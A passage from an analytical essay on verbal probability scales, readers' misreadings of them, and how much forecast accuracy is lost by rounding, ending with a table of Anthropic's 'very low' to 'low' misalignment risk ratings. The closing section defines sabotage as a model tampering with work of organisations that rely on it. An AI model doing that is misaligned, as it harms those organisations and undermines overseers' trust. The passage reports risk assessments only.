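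The third scale belongs to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets it out for the scientists who write the panel's reports. The IPCC's 2021 report still used the same ranges for "likely", "very likely" and "very unlikely", according to *Communicating Scientific Uncertainty is Vital to Improve Climate Literacy* (2021) from the R Street Institute, an American think tank.

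| Step | ICD 203 (US) | Probability Yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Almost no chance, 1–5% | Remote chance, above 0 to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| 2 | Very unlikely, 5–20% | Highly unlikely, about 10–20% | Very unlikely, 0–10% |
| 3 | Unlikely, 20–45% | Unlikely, about 25–35% | Unlikely, 0–33% |
| 4 | Roughly even chance, 45–55% | Realistic possibility, about 40% to just under 50% | About as likely as not, 33–66% |
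| 5 | Likely, 55–80% | Likely or probable, about 55–75% | Likely, 66–100% |
| 6 | Very likely, 80–95% | Highly likely, about 80–90% | Very likely, 90–100% |
| Highest | Almost certain, 95–99% | Almost certain, about 95% to just under 100% | Virtually certain, 99–100% |

The scales match words to probabilities differently. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. "Very likely" means 80–95% to an American analyst and 90–100% to an IPCC author, so the two ranges overlap only between 90% and 95%. Someone who reads both kinds of report has to remember which scale each one uses.

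The British ranges also have gaps between them. An exactly even chance falls between "realistic possibility" and "likely", although the yardstick's limits are approximate, so an analyst could presumably stretch one range to include it.

The IPCC's ranges have the opposite problem, because they overlap. "Likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%, including the whole of "very likely" and "virtually certain". This lets an author who knows only that a probability is at least two in three say so without setting an upper limit. But most readers would assume that an author who meant 95% would have written "very likely", so they would take "likely" to stop at about 90%. Wintle and colleagues point out that the IPCC intends the wider range, which is not intuitive. They also cite an experiment in which people's readings were less drawn towards the middle when they saw both ends of the range ("66–100%")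 than when they saw only one ("> 66%"). The IPCC's older table gave only one end for most phrases, and the 2010 guidance gives both.

Kent's table could not distinguish a one-in-a-million risk of AI catastrophe from a 10% risk. Under ICD 203, the 10% risk is "very unlikely" and the smaller one falls below the scale, which starts at 1%. The British and IPCC scales can also distinguish the two, but a British analyst would still use "remote chance" for both one in a million and 5%, and an IPCC author would use "exceptionally unlikely" for both one in a million and 1%.

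All three institutions separate likelihood from confidence. American analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, and British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low using separate criteria. Mastrandrea and colleagues told IPCC authors not to treat confidence as a probability, and not to use "about as likely as not" when they don't know. A reader given only "50%" can't tell whether the writer thinks the chances are even or doesn't know.

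### Readers who could look up the answer

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether the IPCC's table works. They showed 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report, such as one on whether heat waves would become more frequent. For each sentence, readers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability the IPCC meant. One group saw only the sentences. Another saw the IPCC's table first and could reopen it at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside every probability phrase.

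Budescu and colleagues counted a reader's range as fully consistent only if both ends lay inside the IPCC's range. For the four main phrases, 6% of the ranges from readers without the table and 13.5% from readers with it met this standard. For "very unlikely", which the IPCC defined as less than 10%, about half of each group gave ranges entirely above 10%. Most readers also ranked some of the phrases in a different order from the IPCC's.

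The test was strict, since a reader who took "likely" to mean 65–85% would fail by one percentage point. But these readers had all seen the table minutes earlier, unlike most readers of a real report. In a later international survey by Budescu and others, which Wintle and colleagues describe, participants clicked the link to the table only about one time in eight. Their readings agreed with the IPCC's meaning 27% of the time when they had the link, and 40% of the time when the range was in brackets after the phrase.

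Laziness partly explains why readers misread words on an agreed scale, but a reader can also know the official meaning of "likely" and still read it in the everyday sense. Wintle and colleagues cite work from the 1980s on weather forecasters, who had learned to attach particular numbers to particular phrases. When the context changed, the forecasters' readings varied as much as other people's.

### The range in brackets

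Wintle and colleagues ran the fullest comparison of formats. They randomly assigned 924 participants to four groups, which all read the same eight sentences from American intelligence reports. One group had no guide, and another had a link to the ICD 203 table. A third could see the numerical range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and the fourth saw it in the sentence itself, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

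They scored each answer by how far the reader's range overlapped with the official one. Suppose a reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 1–15%, while ICD 203 gives 5–20%:

- Together the two ranges stretch from 1% to 20%, which is 19 points.
- They share the stretch from 5% to 15%, which is 10 points.
- The overlap is 10 / 19, or 52.6%.

If the ranges don't meet, the score is negative. A reader who answered 1–4% would score (4 − 5) / (20 − 1), or about −5%.

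Readers averaged 32% without a guide, 39% with the link, 40% with the mouse-over and 66% with the range in brackets. Fewer than half of the people with the link ever clicked on it, and those who did used it for an average of two sentences out of eight. Among people who used their guide at least once, the averages were 44% for the link and 49% for the mouse-over, still far below the brackets. That comparison slightly understates how much the table helps, since these people had ignored it for most of the sentences.

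The 40% from the international survey appears to be the share of single best estimates that fell inside the official range, while the 66% is an average overlap between two ranges. The difference between these figures therefore doesn't show that Wintle and colleagues' readers did much better. The reader in the example scores only 52.6% on overlap, but she would count as a complete success on the survey's measure if her best estimate were 10%. Wintle and colleagues give enough figures to compare the two studies on the same measure.

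| Readers | Measure | No guide | Table available | Range in brackets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National survey, 2012 (IPCC scale) | Best estimate inside range | 21% | 19% | 30% |
| International survey, 2014 (IPCC scale) | Best estimate inside range | not reported | 27% | 40% |
| Wintle and colleagues (ICD 203) | Best estimate inside range | 59% | 64% | 82% |
| International survey, 2014 (IPCC scale) | Average overlap | not reported | 18.5% | 33.6% |
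| Wintle and colleagues (ICD 203) | Average overlap | 32% | 39% | 66% |

Brackets produced higher agreement than the table in every row that has both, but agreement with ICD 203 is about twice as high as agreement with the IPCC scale. Much of this gap probably comes from the scales themselves. Someone who reads "very likely" as 80–95%, with a best estimate of 85%, matches ICD 203 perfectly. Against the IPCC's 90–100%, the same reading scores an overlap of 25%, and the best estimate falls outside the range. The subjects differed too, and climate readers may have resisted some sentences because of their existing beliefs.

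Even in the best case, 18% of readers' best estimates fell outside the range printed in the sentence. Readers were asked what the report's writers meant, so their own opinions about Afghanistan should not have mattered. Readers who were better with numbers kept closer to the official ranges, which suggests that some of the others did not fully understand what the bracketed ranges were for.

### Scales built from how people read

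Instead of trying to change how its readers interpret probability phrases, an institution could fit the scale to their interpretations. Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales this way in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*. One of their methods averages readers' membership curves, which show how well each probability fits a phrase, and puts the boundary between two neighbouring phrases where their curves cross. For instance, if 75% fits "likely" and "very likely" equally well, "very likely" starts there. Their other method does the same with the distribution of the values that people think fit each phrase best.

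The scale for climate reports came from the answers of about 350 Americans per phrase and was checked against answers from Britain and Australia. With the curve method, "very unlikely" covered 0–15%, "unlikely" 15–40%, "likely" 40–75% and "very likely" 75–100%. Readers' best estimates fell inside these ranges 43% of the time, and inside the other method's ranges 40% of the time. They fell inside the IPCC's ranges only 27% of the time in Britain and 25% in Australia, although these readers had the IPCC's table available and had never seen the new one. The Australian figure lies outside its own printed margin of error, 29% to 38%, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, but even 38% is below the new scale's lower result of 40%.

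This is a clear improvement, though most readings were still wrong. The new scale is also awkward because "likely" begins at 40%, so a scientist would have to use the word for some events that will probably not happen. The scale has only four phrases and none for an even chance, so its two middle phrases have to meet somewhere near 50%.

The results for intelligence were less clear. Ho and colleagues built a scale from the ratings of 34 Canadian analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. With the curve method, the full version agreed with the British analysts' readings 79% of the time, against 53% for the American ranges and 56% for an older British scale. Each of the two lower averages includes a phrase missing from its scale, and without those phrases they are about 60% and 50%.

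Most of the American scale's remaining shortfall comes from its two ends. None of the British analysts' values for "remote chance" fell within 1–5%, and only 12% of their values for "almost certain" fell within 95–99%. The format of the task may partly explain this. The Canadian analysts had rated only multiples of 10%, and the British analysts did a similar task. With those options, a value can fall within 1–5% or 95–99% only if someone rates two neighbouring numbers as equally good. When Ho and colleagues dropped the end phrases and kept the other five, the new scales lost their advantage, scoring 78% and 79% compared with 81% for the American ranges.

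A scale based on how readers already interpret probability words helps when the official scale is far from those interpretations, as the IPCC's is. It is hard to show that such a scale improves on ICD 203. It also builds in readers' tendency to interpret extreme phrases too moderately, which makes it poorly suited to describing rare disasters. Wintle and colleagues suggest reserving some words for very narrow ranges such as 0–1%, but readers would then have to recognise that those words mark the end of the scale.

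### Do professionals read the phrases as the scales define them?

Analysts might interpret probability phrases more accurately than the public because they use these scales in their work. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, gave 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets a chart of people with possible links to an insurgent group. An English probability phrase labelled each link, and participants estimated the chance that each person belonged to the group. The phrases were the seven from the British yardstick plus "roughly even chance" from ICD 203.

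For most phrases, the typical reading was close to the official one. The median was 70% for "likely", 85% for "highly likely" and 50% for "roughly even chance". The typical reading was too high for two phrases. "Remote chance", which means 5% at most on both the British and American scales, had a median of 30%, the same as "unlikely" and three times as high as "highly unlikely". Individual readings ranged from 5% to 65%. "Realistic possibility", which British analysts are supposed to use for a chance of just under 50%, had a median of 60%.

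The participants were Dutch, the phrases were in a foreign language and came from other countries' scales, and the participants had no table of definitions. The study therefore shows how an allied officer might read a British or American report without the table, not whether analysts follow their own scale. But language doesn't fully explain the results, because the British analysts in the study by Ho and colleagues put "remote chance" at about 17% on average. Dhami and colleagues also cite a study in which none of the British analysts listed "realistic possibility" among the phrases they would use themselves.

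The trouble with "realistic possibility" should have been predictable. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers agreed reasonably well on the meaning of "likely" and "probable" but not "possible". The UK Government says it chose its terms with the help of academic research, to match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible. "Realistic possibility" does not seem to meet that standard, and it has the same fault as Kent's "serious possibility".

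The Dutch readings did fall within most of NATO's ranges, which are very broad. Widening a scale's ranges can always increase agreement, but readers then learn less from the agreed phrase.

### If the numbers do the work, why keep the words?

Only the format that put numbers in the sentence made a large difference. This weakens the case for an agreed scale as an alternative to numbers, since readers seem to need a numerical range beside the phrase to understand it as intended. But no group in these experiments saw the range without the phrase, so the results can't show whether the phrase helped, did nothing or pulled some readers away from the range.

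The institution also sets the range in brackets, so an analyst who believes 60% and one who believes 78% would both print "likely (55–80%)". At an IPCC meeting on communication, David Budescu proposed letting authors narrow the range when they have better evidence (IPCC, 2016). "Likely" might stand for 60–85% by default, but such authors could write "likely (65–75%)". The IPCC's guidance already goes further on paper. In it, Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors that when they have enough information, they should preferably give a probability range or a full distribution and leave out the phrases.

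The UK Government prefers words because it worries, as the US National Intelligence Council did in 2007, that figures would look too precise when most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data. This is a fair objection to a single percentage, but a weaker one to a range such as "55–75%", which is visibly rough and is what readers are already supposed to understand by "likely".

Vague words can also accommodate disagreement between experts, which Budescu and colleagues count as an advantage. If one IPCC author puts a finding at 70% and another puts it at 85%, both can accept "likely". This helps a panel that must agree on a text, and an agreed scale at least limits how much disagreement a phrase can cover. Kent's board had no such limit when it used "serious possibility". But "likely" still hides the 15-point gap between the two IPCC authors, which a policymaker might well want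 to know about.

People also find words easier and more natural than numbers, which some readers struggle with. Dhami and colleagues accept this, but they note that a phrase can seem to recommend a policy when the analyst meant only to state a likelihood. Printing both words and numbers would serve readers who prefer either form.

One case suggests that institutions might accept adding numbers to their probability words. From 2004 to 2011, a Canadian intelligence unit under Alan Barnes added scores out of ten to its phrases, such as saying that a war was "very unlikely (1/10)". By his account, which Wintle and colleagues summarise, the staff resisted at first because the figures might look like scientific measurements, but they got used to them, and the numbers made people pay closer attention to the judgments. Barnes was promoting the scheme and describing his own unit, so this is not strong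 evidence that it improved anyone's decisions. It does show that analysts can use both words and numbers for years.

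## How much accuracy is lost when a probability is rounded to a phrase?

Even readers who have memorized an agreed scale can't tell which number within a phrase's range the writer meant. That matters only if the exact number was meaningful, which Mark Lowenthal doubted when he asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance. Answering his question requires a way to score forecasts and a very large number of them.

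### Two scoring rules

A single forecast is hard to judge. If an analyst gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the analyst may have judged badly or had bad luck. Luck tends to even out over many forecasts, so researchers score each one and average the scores.

The Brier score is the usual measure of forecast accuracy. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower scores are better. Friedman and colleagues use the example of a forecaster who gives a 60% chance that Bashar al-Assad will lose the Syrian presidency by the end of 2018. The forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if he loses it and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if he stays. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

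Without squaring, forecasters would have a reason to exaggerate. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with a fair die and a naive score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. One face has about a 17% chance of coming up. A forecaster who says 17% before every roll averages 0.72, but one who says 5% averages 0.80, even though 5% is wrong. The Brier score, for which lower is better, doesn't reward this exaggeration. Someone who believes 60% and says so can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.40 for saying 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honesty gives the best expected score.

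A short formula covers all such cases. If the true chance is p and the forecaster states q, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first part is unavoidable, because even a perfect forecaster can't know how a 60% event will turn out. The second part is the penalty for stating the wrong number.

The logarithmic score is also proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and scores closer to zero are better. The 60% forecast scores −0.51 if Assad goes and −0.92 if he stays. The two rules differ most when a forecaster is confidently wrong. If an event happens after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier score is 0.980. A 0.1% forecast scores 0.998, which is hardly any worse, but the logarithmic score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. A 0% forecast scores minus infinity, and no later forecasts can make up for it.

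### What rounding does to a score

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), a paper on luck and skill in forecasting tournaments, splits the average Brier score into three parts for a forecaster who sorts events into groups. Uncertainty depends on how often the events happen overall, which the forecaster can't change. Reliability is how well each group's label matches how often its events happen, for example whether about 30% of the events in a 20–40% group happen. Resolution is how well the groups separate events with different chances, and a forecaster can improve it by using more groups.

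Lowenthal's question can be illustrated by a forecaster who gives 60% to a hundred events and 70% to another hundred. If 60 of the first hundred happen and 70 of the second, her average Brier score is 0.225. Under ICD 203 both numbers become "likely" (55–80%), which has a midpoint of 67.5%. If she had said 67.5% every time, she would have scored 0.228, about 1.4% worse. Most of this loss is in resolution, because she has merged two groups that differed. The rest is in reliability, because 67.5% is slightly too high for a combined group in which 65% of the events happened.

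Now suppose 65 events happen in each hundred. Her distinction between 60% and 70% didn't match any real difference, so rounding improves her score from 0.230 to 0.228.

So rounding can test whether a forecaster's fine distinctions are real. If rounding worsens her scores over many questions, the distinctions contained information. The example suggests that the effect may be small, since even when the difference between 6-in-10 and 7-in-10 is real, losing it worsens a Brier score by little more than 1%.

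### The tournament forecasts

Friedman and colleagues tested 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 yes-or-no questions in the Good Judgment Project between 2011 and 2015. The volunteers could state any whole percentage. About half of their forecasts were multiples of ten, another quarter were other multiples of five, and the rest fell between multiples of five.

The test had four steps:

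1. Average the Brier scores of a group of forecasters on each question.
2. Replace every forecast with the midpoint of the range it falls in, so that on ICD 203's scale 60% becomes 67.5%.
3. Score the rounded forecasts and work out the percentage change on each question. If a group's score goes from 0.160 to 0.200, the rounding loss is 25%.
4. Take the mean and the median of these losses across the questions.

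Analyzing the data by question reduces the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions. This is the cautious choice, because a thousand forecasts about the same election all depend on one result. Rounding to the midpoint of each range is less clearly right, because forecasts may cluster at one end. Friedman and colleagues therefore also rounded to the average of the forecasts within each range, and their findings still held.

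Friedman and colleagues also tested two coarser scales, which match habits they saw in official reports. In 2017, the US intelligence agencies published an assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 presidential election. Friedman and colleagues point out that it included a seven-grade scale of likelihood but used none of the scale's terms in its key judgments. The CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, and the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". Readers could judge the likelihood only from these confidence levels, of which there are three. Friedman and colleagues represented them by dividing the probability scale into thirds, with midpoints of 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%.

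Other reports offer only a verb such as "we judge" or "we assess". The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes used such a verb to say that all key parts of a biological weapons programme were active. The verb implies little more than that the writers thought the claim more likely than not. This amounts to a two-step scale with midpoints of 25% and 75%.

The table gives the mean rounding loss for each group, with the median in brackets. Superforecasters are the top 2% of performers in each year of the tournament. The trained groups had an hour's instruction in forecasting and worked in teams.

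| Forecasters | Mean Brier score before rounding | Seven ICD 203 phrases | Three confidence levels | Two steps ("we judge") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

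### Why the superforecasters' losses look so large

The 562% loss is a percentage of a very small number. On a two-step scale every forecast becomes 25% or 75%, so the best (lowest) possible Brier score on any question is 0.25², or 0.0625. The superforecasters' median score before rounding was 0.032, so on at least half of the questions, rounding to two steps was bound to make their score at least nearly twice as high.

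Percentage losses become very large on the easiest questions. If everyone in a group gives 5% to an event that doesn't happen, the group scores 0.0025. Rounding to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, a loss of 2,400%. On a harder question, the same rise of 0.06 might take a score from 0.20 to 0.26, a loss of 30%. A few easy questions can pull up the mean for the whole set, which is why the superforecasters' mean loss is 562% while their median loss is 141.7%.

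A forecaster who is 95% sure and writes only "we judge" has left out most of what she knows. But an agreed scale of phrases would also prevent most of that loss, so the ICD 203 column is the one that matters for the case for numbers. The losses there are small: a score of 0.153 that gets 0.7% worse becomes 0.154. They are statistically significant, but a reader of a single report would not notice them.

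The design of the scale makes more difference. Friedman and colleagues also tried seven steps of equal width, like those in the 2017 report on Russia. The superforecasters' mean loss rose from 6.1% to 40.4%, and their median loss from 1.7% to 10.2%. The lowest equal step runs from 0 to 14%, so a forecast of 1% becomes 7%, whereas ICD 203 has a separate phrase for anything up to 5%. An institution reluctant to print numbers could avoid much of the loss by using phrases that cover narrow ranges at both ends of its scale.

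The small losses also assume that a reader who sees "almost no chance" thinks of 3%. The Dutch analysts and cadets who read "remote chance", a phrase for the same range, typically thought of 30%. If the true chance is 3%, reading it as 30% adds 0.27², or 0.073, to the expected Brier score, far more than the 0.0004 added by rounding a 5% forecast to 3%.

### How many grades can people tell apart?

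For each question, Friedman and colleagues also found the smallest number of equal steps at which rounding no longer made the median score significantly worse. The average was 6.1 steps, though 42% of the questions needed more than seven.

They repeated this for each person. The average superforecaster could use 11.3 steps, almost exactly the number of phrases that Kent and Foster drew up and then abandoned. Other people could use far fewer. The study's simplest statistical model implies about 3.6 steps for a man of average age and accuracy who was never a superforecaster, fewer than the five in Kent's final table.

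That low figure doesn't mean everyone else should stick to four phrases. A small loss is harder to detect when a person has made fewer forecasts, so some people may have had finer judgment than their records could show. The number of questions people answered was one of the better predictors of how many steps they could use. An hour of training in probability added about two-thirds of a step. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no detectable difference once the researchers had allowed for accuracy, which counts against the view that only Kent's "mathematicians" should give numbers.

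### Near zero, rounding sometimes helped

For estimates of AI catastrophe, the accuracy lost at low probabilities matters more than the average loss. Jeffrey Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains in accuracy from using precise numbers were especially large for very rare events, such as mass atrocities. This holds for superforecasters. When Friedman and colleagues rounded superforecasters' forecasts between 0 and 14% to the midpoint of that range, the median Brier score became 32.2% worse and the median logarithmic score 55.0% worse.

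For forecasters as a whole, however, rounding made the mean Brier score 3.4% worse but improved the median by 0.5%. It improved the mean logarithmic score by 1.1% and the median by 7.5%. The results for forecasts above 86% are identical, because a 3% chance that an event will happen is the same as a 97% chance that it won't.

The logarithmic score shows how rounding can help. Suppose a forecaster says 1% and rounding changes it to 7%. If the event doesn't happen, rounding lowers her score by about 0.06. If it does, rounding raises her score by about 2, because 7% was a much less confident mistake. The gain from one such event offsets the loss from about thirty that don't happen, so rounding helps if events she puts at 1% happen more than about 3% of the time. Ordinary forecasters seem to have been overconfident enough for this to matter. Friedman and colleagues had already reduced the penalty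 for the worst errors by changing every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% before taking logarithms. They had to do this because 19% of the forecasts were at one of these extremes, and a single error there would have meant an infinite penalty.

A very low number from someone with no record of accuracy on unlikely events could thus be less accurate than the phrase it would replace. This qualifies the case for numbers, but the evidence comes from rounding to steps 14 percentage points wide. It does not show that rounding 0.4% to 3% would improve an estimate of AI risk.

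### What the test leaves out

On average, forecasters made their forecasts 76 days before the question closed. Friedman and colleagues found much the same pattern at short and long horizons within the tournament, and the result did not come from a few easy last-minute forecasts. But they say the data cannot describe forecasts that look several years ahead. Perhaps nobody can tell 6-in-10 from 7-in-10 over the decades that many AI estimates cover.

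All the volunteers in the tournament gave numbers, which the researchers later converted to phrases, so the study did not randomly assign some people to use phrases and compare the results. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst who picks a phrase from a scale must already have decided roughly where on the scale the judgment belongs. That is reasonable for ICD 203, but less convincing for people who think in words from the start, since having to choose a number may make them think more or less carefully.

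Forecasters have also criticised rounding as a test of precision, partly because it can lose information even when the loss is too small to detect. People probably have a rough sense of likelihood, with some error around it, rather than seven or eleven fixed levels. Someone who hesitates between 10% and 15% and settles on 12% may convey a little information even if she could never reliably tell 12% from 13%. On this view, the number of steps at which losses become undetectable depends as much on the amount of data as on the forecaster.

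Another complaint is that rounding to equally spaced probabilities discards much larger differences in odds near zero and 100% than in the middle. Moving from 51% to 55% hardly changes the odds, but moving from 96% to 99.99999%, a step of about the same size, takes them from 24 to 1 to about ten million to 1. Rounding can also improve a small set of forecasts by chance, if it moves a few numbers closer to the actual outcomes.

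Some critics would add random noise instead. They would convert each probability to log odds, shift it up or down at random, and see how much noise it takes to make the score noticeably worse. This avoids the accidental improvements that rounding can cause, but it has a worse problem when combined with the logarithmic score. Shifting a 75% forecast by one unit in either direction gives about 89% or 52%, and the score falls by an average of 0.093 whether or not the event happens. For any forecast, balanced noise lowers the score by the same average amount under either outcome, so the size of the fall can't depend on whether the forecaster was any good. Rounding is crude, but its effect on the score does depend on what happened.

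### A small loss in score, a large change in risk

Suppose one forecaster gives human extinction from AI by 2100 a 0.4% chance, and another gives it 3%. Both would use ICD 203's lowest phrase, "almost no chance" or "remote". That phrase officially covers 1% to 5%, but an analyst restricted to the scale would have no better choice for 0.4%, and Friedman and colleagues put even forecasts of 0% in that range. A reader who takes the midpoint will read both forecasts as 3%.

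If 0.4% is right, the formula gives the cost of rounding it up to 3%:

(0.03 − 0.004)² = 0.026² = 0.00068

This penalty is tiny on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0.25. It equals the penalty for saying 52.6% when the true chance is 50%, a mistake nobody would worry about. But the reader now thinks extinction is 7.5 times as likely as the forecaster believes.

Losing the difference between 0.4% and 3% could easily change a decision. Suppose a government can spend $10 billion on a safeguard that would certainly prevent a disaster costing $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening. At 3%, the expected damage is $30 billion, so the government should buy it. At 0.4%, the expected damage is $4 billion, so the government would overpay by $6 billion. These figures are invented, and putting a price on extinction raises its own problems,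 but the two probabilities would lead to different choices in any decision with a threshold between them.

The Brier score barely changes when a forecast moves from 0.4% to 3% because of how it weights different decisions. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), a paper on thunderstorm forecasts, defines a decision threshold as the forecast probability at which a user takes action. In simple models of such decisions, the Brier score gives every threshold equal weight, like an average over users who act at 1%, 2%, and so on up to 99%. Moving the forecast from 0.4% to 3% affects only users whose thresholds lie in that range, which covers 2.6% of the scale. Equal weights may be sensible for weather forecasts that serve many kinds of user. But for a danger so severe that a government might act on a 1% chance, nearly all the decisions that matter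 have thresholds at the bottom of the scale.

*Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) describes another limitation of the Brier score, which penalizes overestimating and underestimating a probability by the same amount equally. Saying 3% when the truth is 0.4% gets the same penalty as saying 0.4% when the truth is 3%. The logarithmic score penalizes the underestimate more, at 0.035 compared with 0.018 for the overestimate, which is closer to how most people would feel about being wrongly reassured. Rounding 0.4% up to 3% also makes the expected logarithmic score 70% worse, but the expected Brier score only 17% worse.

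The average rounding loss of 0.7% can't settle whether AI risk estimates need numbers, because it comes from ordinary political questions and a measure that is scarcely affected by differences between very small probabilities. The case for using numbers near zero depends on which decisions they could change and on whether anyone can tell 0.4% from 3%. The tournament results give reason to doubt that most forecasters can.

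### Scoring a forecast that has no number

Nobody can score an undefined phrase, either, until somebody assigns it a number. In 2006, the analysis firm Stratfor forecast that an Iranian cleric had "a fair chance" of joining the Assembly of Experts, the same phrase that the Joint Chiefs had used about Cuba. Stratfor could say it had predicted this if he got in, or that "fair" had meant "not too good" if he didn't. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, who discuss this forecast, expect forecasters' memories of what they meant to shift this way, without any dishonesty.

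Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, tried to score forecasts of 237 events from 14 documents by Stratfor, the defence publisher Jane's and the US intelligence agencies. At least three experienced readers studied each document and wrote down the probability they thought it conveyed for each event, leaving aside their own opinions. Other people, who hadn't seen the documents, researched whether the events had happened. The researchers then averaged the readers' numbers and scored the averages like ordinary forecasts.

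The readers agreed moderately well, though one reader's numbers averaged 71% and another's 62% for the same documents. The outcomes were also hard to establish. When two people both gave a verdict on whether an event had happened, they agreed only 79% of the time, and 50 of the 237 events never got a usable answer. One American estimate said Turkey was "determined to eliminate" a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. The three readers put the chance that Turkey would do so at 70%, 30% and 50%, and the two people who checked disagreed about whether it had. A percentage in the estimate would have settled the readers' disagreement but not the one about the outcome, because nobody had defined what would count as eliminating a safe haven.

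Even so, the inferred probabilities were only about 11 points away from the actual frequencies on average. Lehner and colleagues put the equivalent figure at roughly 15 points for political experts who had given numbers directly in Philip Tetlock's studies. The comparison is loose because the questions were different, but it suggests that a panel of careful readers can extract some usable information from vague forecasts. This takes a lot of work, and the resulting probabilities reflect the panel's interpretation of the document, which may differ from what the writer meant.

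Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, compared 99 forecasts from 41 intelligence reports with a prediction market run within the intelligence agencies, in which analysts traded on the same questions. Five other analysts put numbers on the reports' forecasts. The market was more accurate by an average of 11 percentage points.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalysed the data and argued that the comparison was unreliable. The five analysts had given their own forecasts before reading each report and stating what probability it conveyed. Their two sets of answers correlated at 0.52. Some correlation is expected, since a sensible analyst's forecast should often agree with a sensible report's. But the analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market, with an average Brier score of 0.194 against 0.188, while the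 numbers they drew from the reports were less accurate, at 0.252. Either the reports' forecasts were worse than the analysts' own, or the analysts introduced errors when they turned the reports into numbers. Mandel thinks the second is more likely, because it is hard to extract a single probability from a whole report and tempting to fall back on one's own opinion.

The five analysts' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362. Some of that spread may come from the questions, since the analyst with the best score judged 75 forecasts and the one with the worst judged only 33. But if the choice of reader can change a report's score by even a fraction of that spread, an agency can't tell from the score whether its writers are good forecasters. That change would be far larger than the loss from rounding to seven defined phrases, which is about 0.001 for a typical score.

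Mandel proposed a trial that would avoid most of these problems. Some analysts would answer a set of questions with ICD 203's phrases, and others would answer the same ones with numbers. Researchers could then convert the phrases to numbers using the official midpoints, or ask the analysts or their readers what numbers the phrases meant. The trial would measure how much accuracy people lose by thinking in words, which rounding other people's numbers cannot do. According to Mandel, it would not be hard to design, but intelligence agencies rarely allow outsiders to run one.

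## Do hedged statements about AI risk hide disagreement?

Most of the evidence so far concerns invasions, elections and the climate, but AI developers also use probability words to describe the dangers of their own products. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has rated catastrophic risk in words often enough for an outsider to follow one phrase for almost a year. With each new model it publishes a system card, a long document on what the model can do and how it behaves, and every few months it publishes a Risk Report covering all its models.

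### A year of "very low"

Many of these ratings concern misalignment, roughly an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend and would object to. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed by the summer of 2025 and described the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) used almost the same words for the risk of sabotage, in which a model tampers with the work of an organisation that relies on it and so makes a later catastrophe more likely.

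Anthropic then developed a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, and began adding a comparison to its ratings. The card for Claude Opus 4.8 gives a rating of "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview", as quoted in *Claude Opus 4.8* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 makes a similar comparison with earlier Sonnet models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, keeps "very low". By September, Anthropic (2026) had changed the rating to "low rather than very low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

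| Date | Models rated | Anthropic's wording |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models deployed by summer 2025 | "very low, but not fully negligible" |
| February 2026 | Mainly Claude Opus 4.6 | "very low but not negligible" |
| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview" |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
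| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | "very low" |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | "low rather than very low" |

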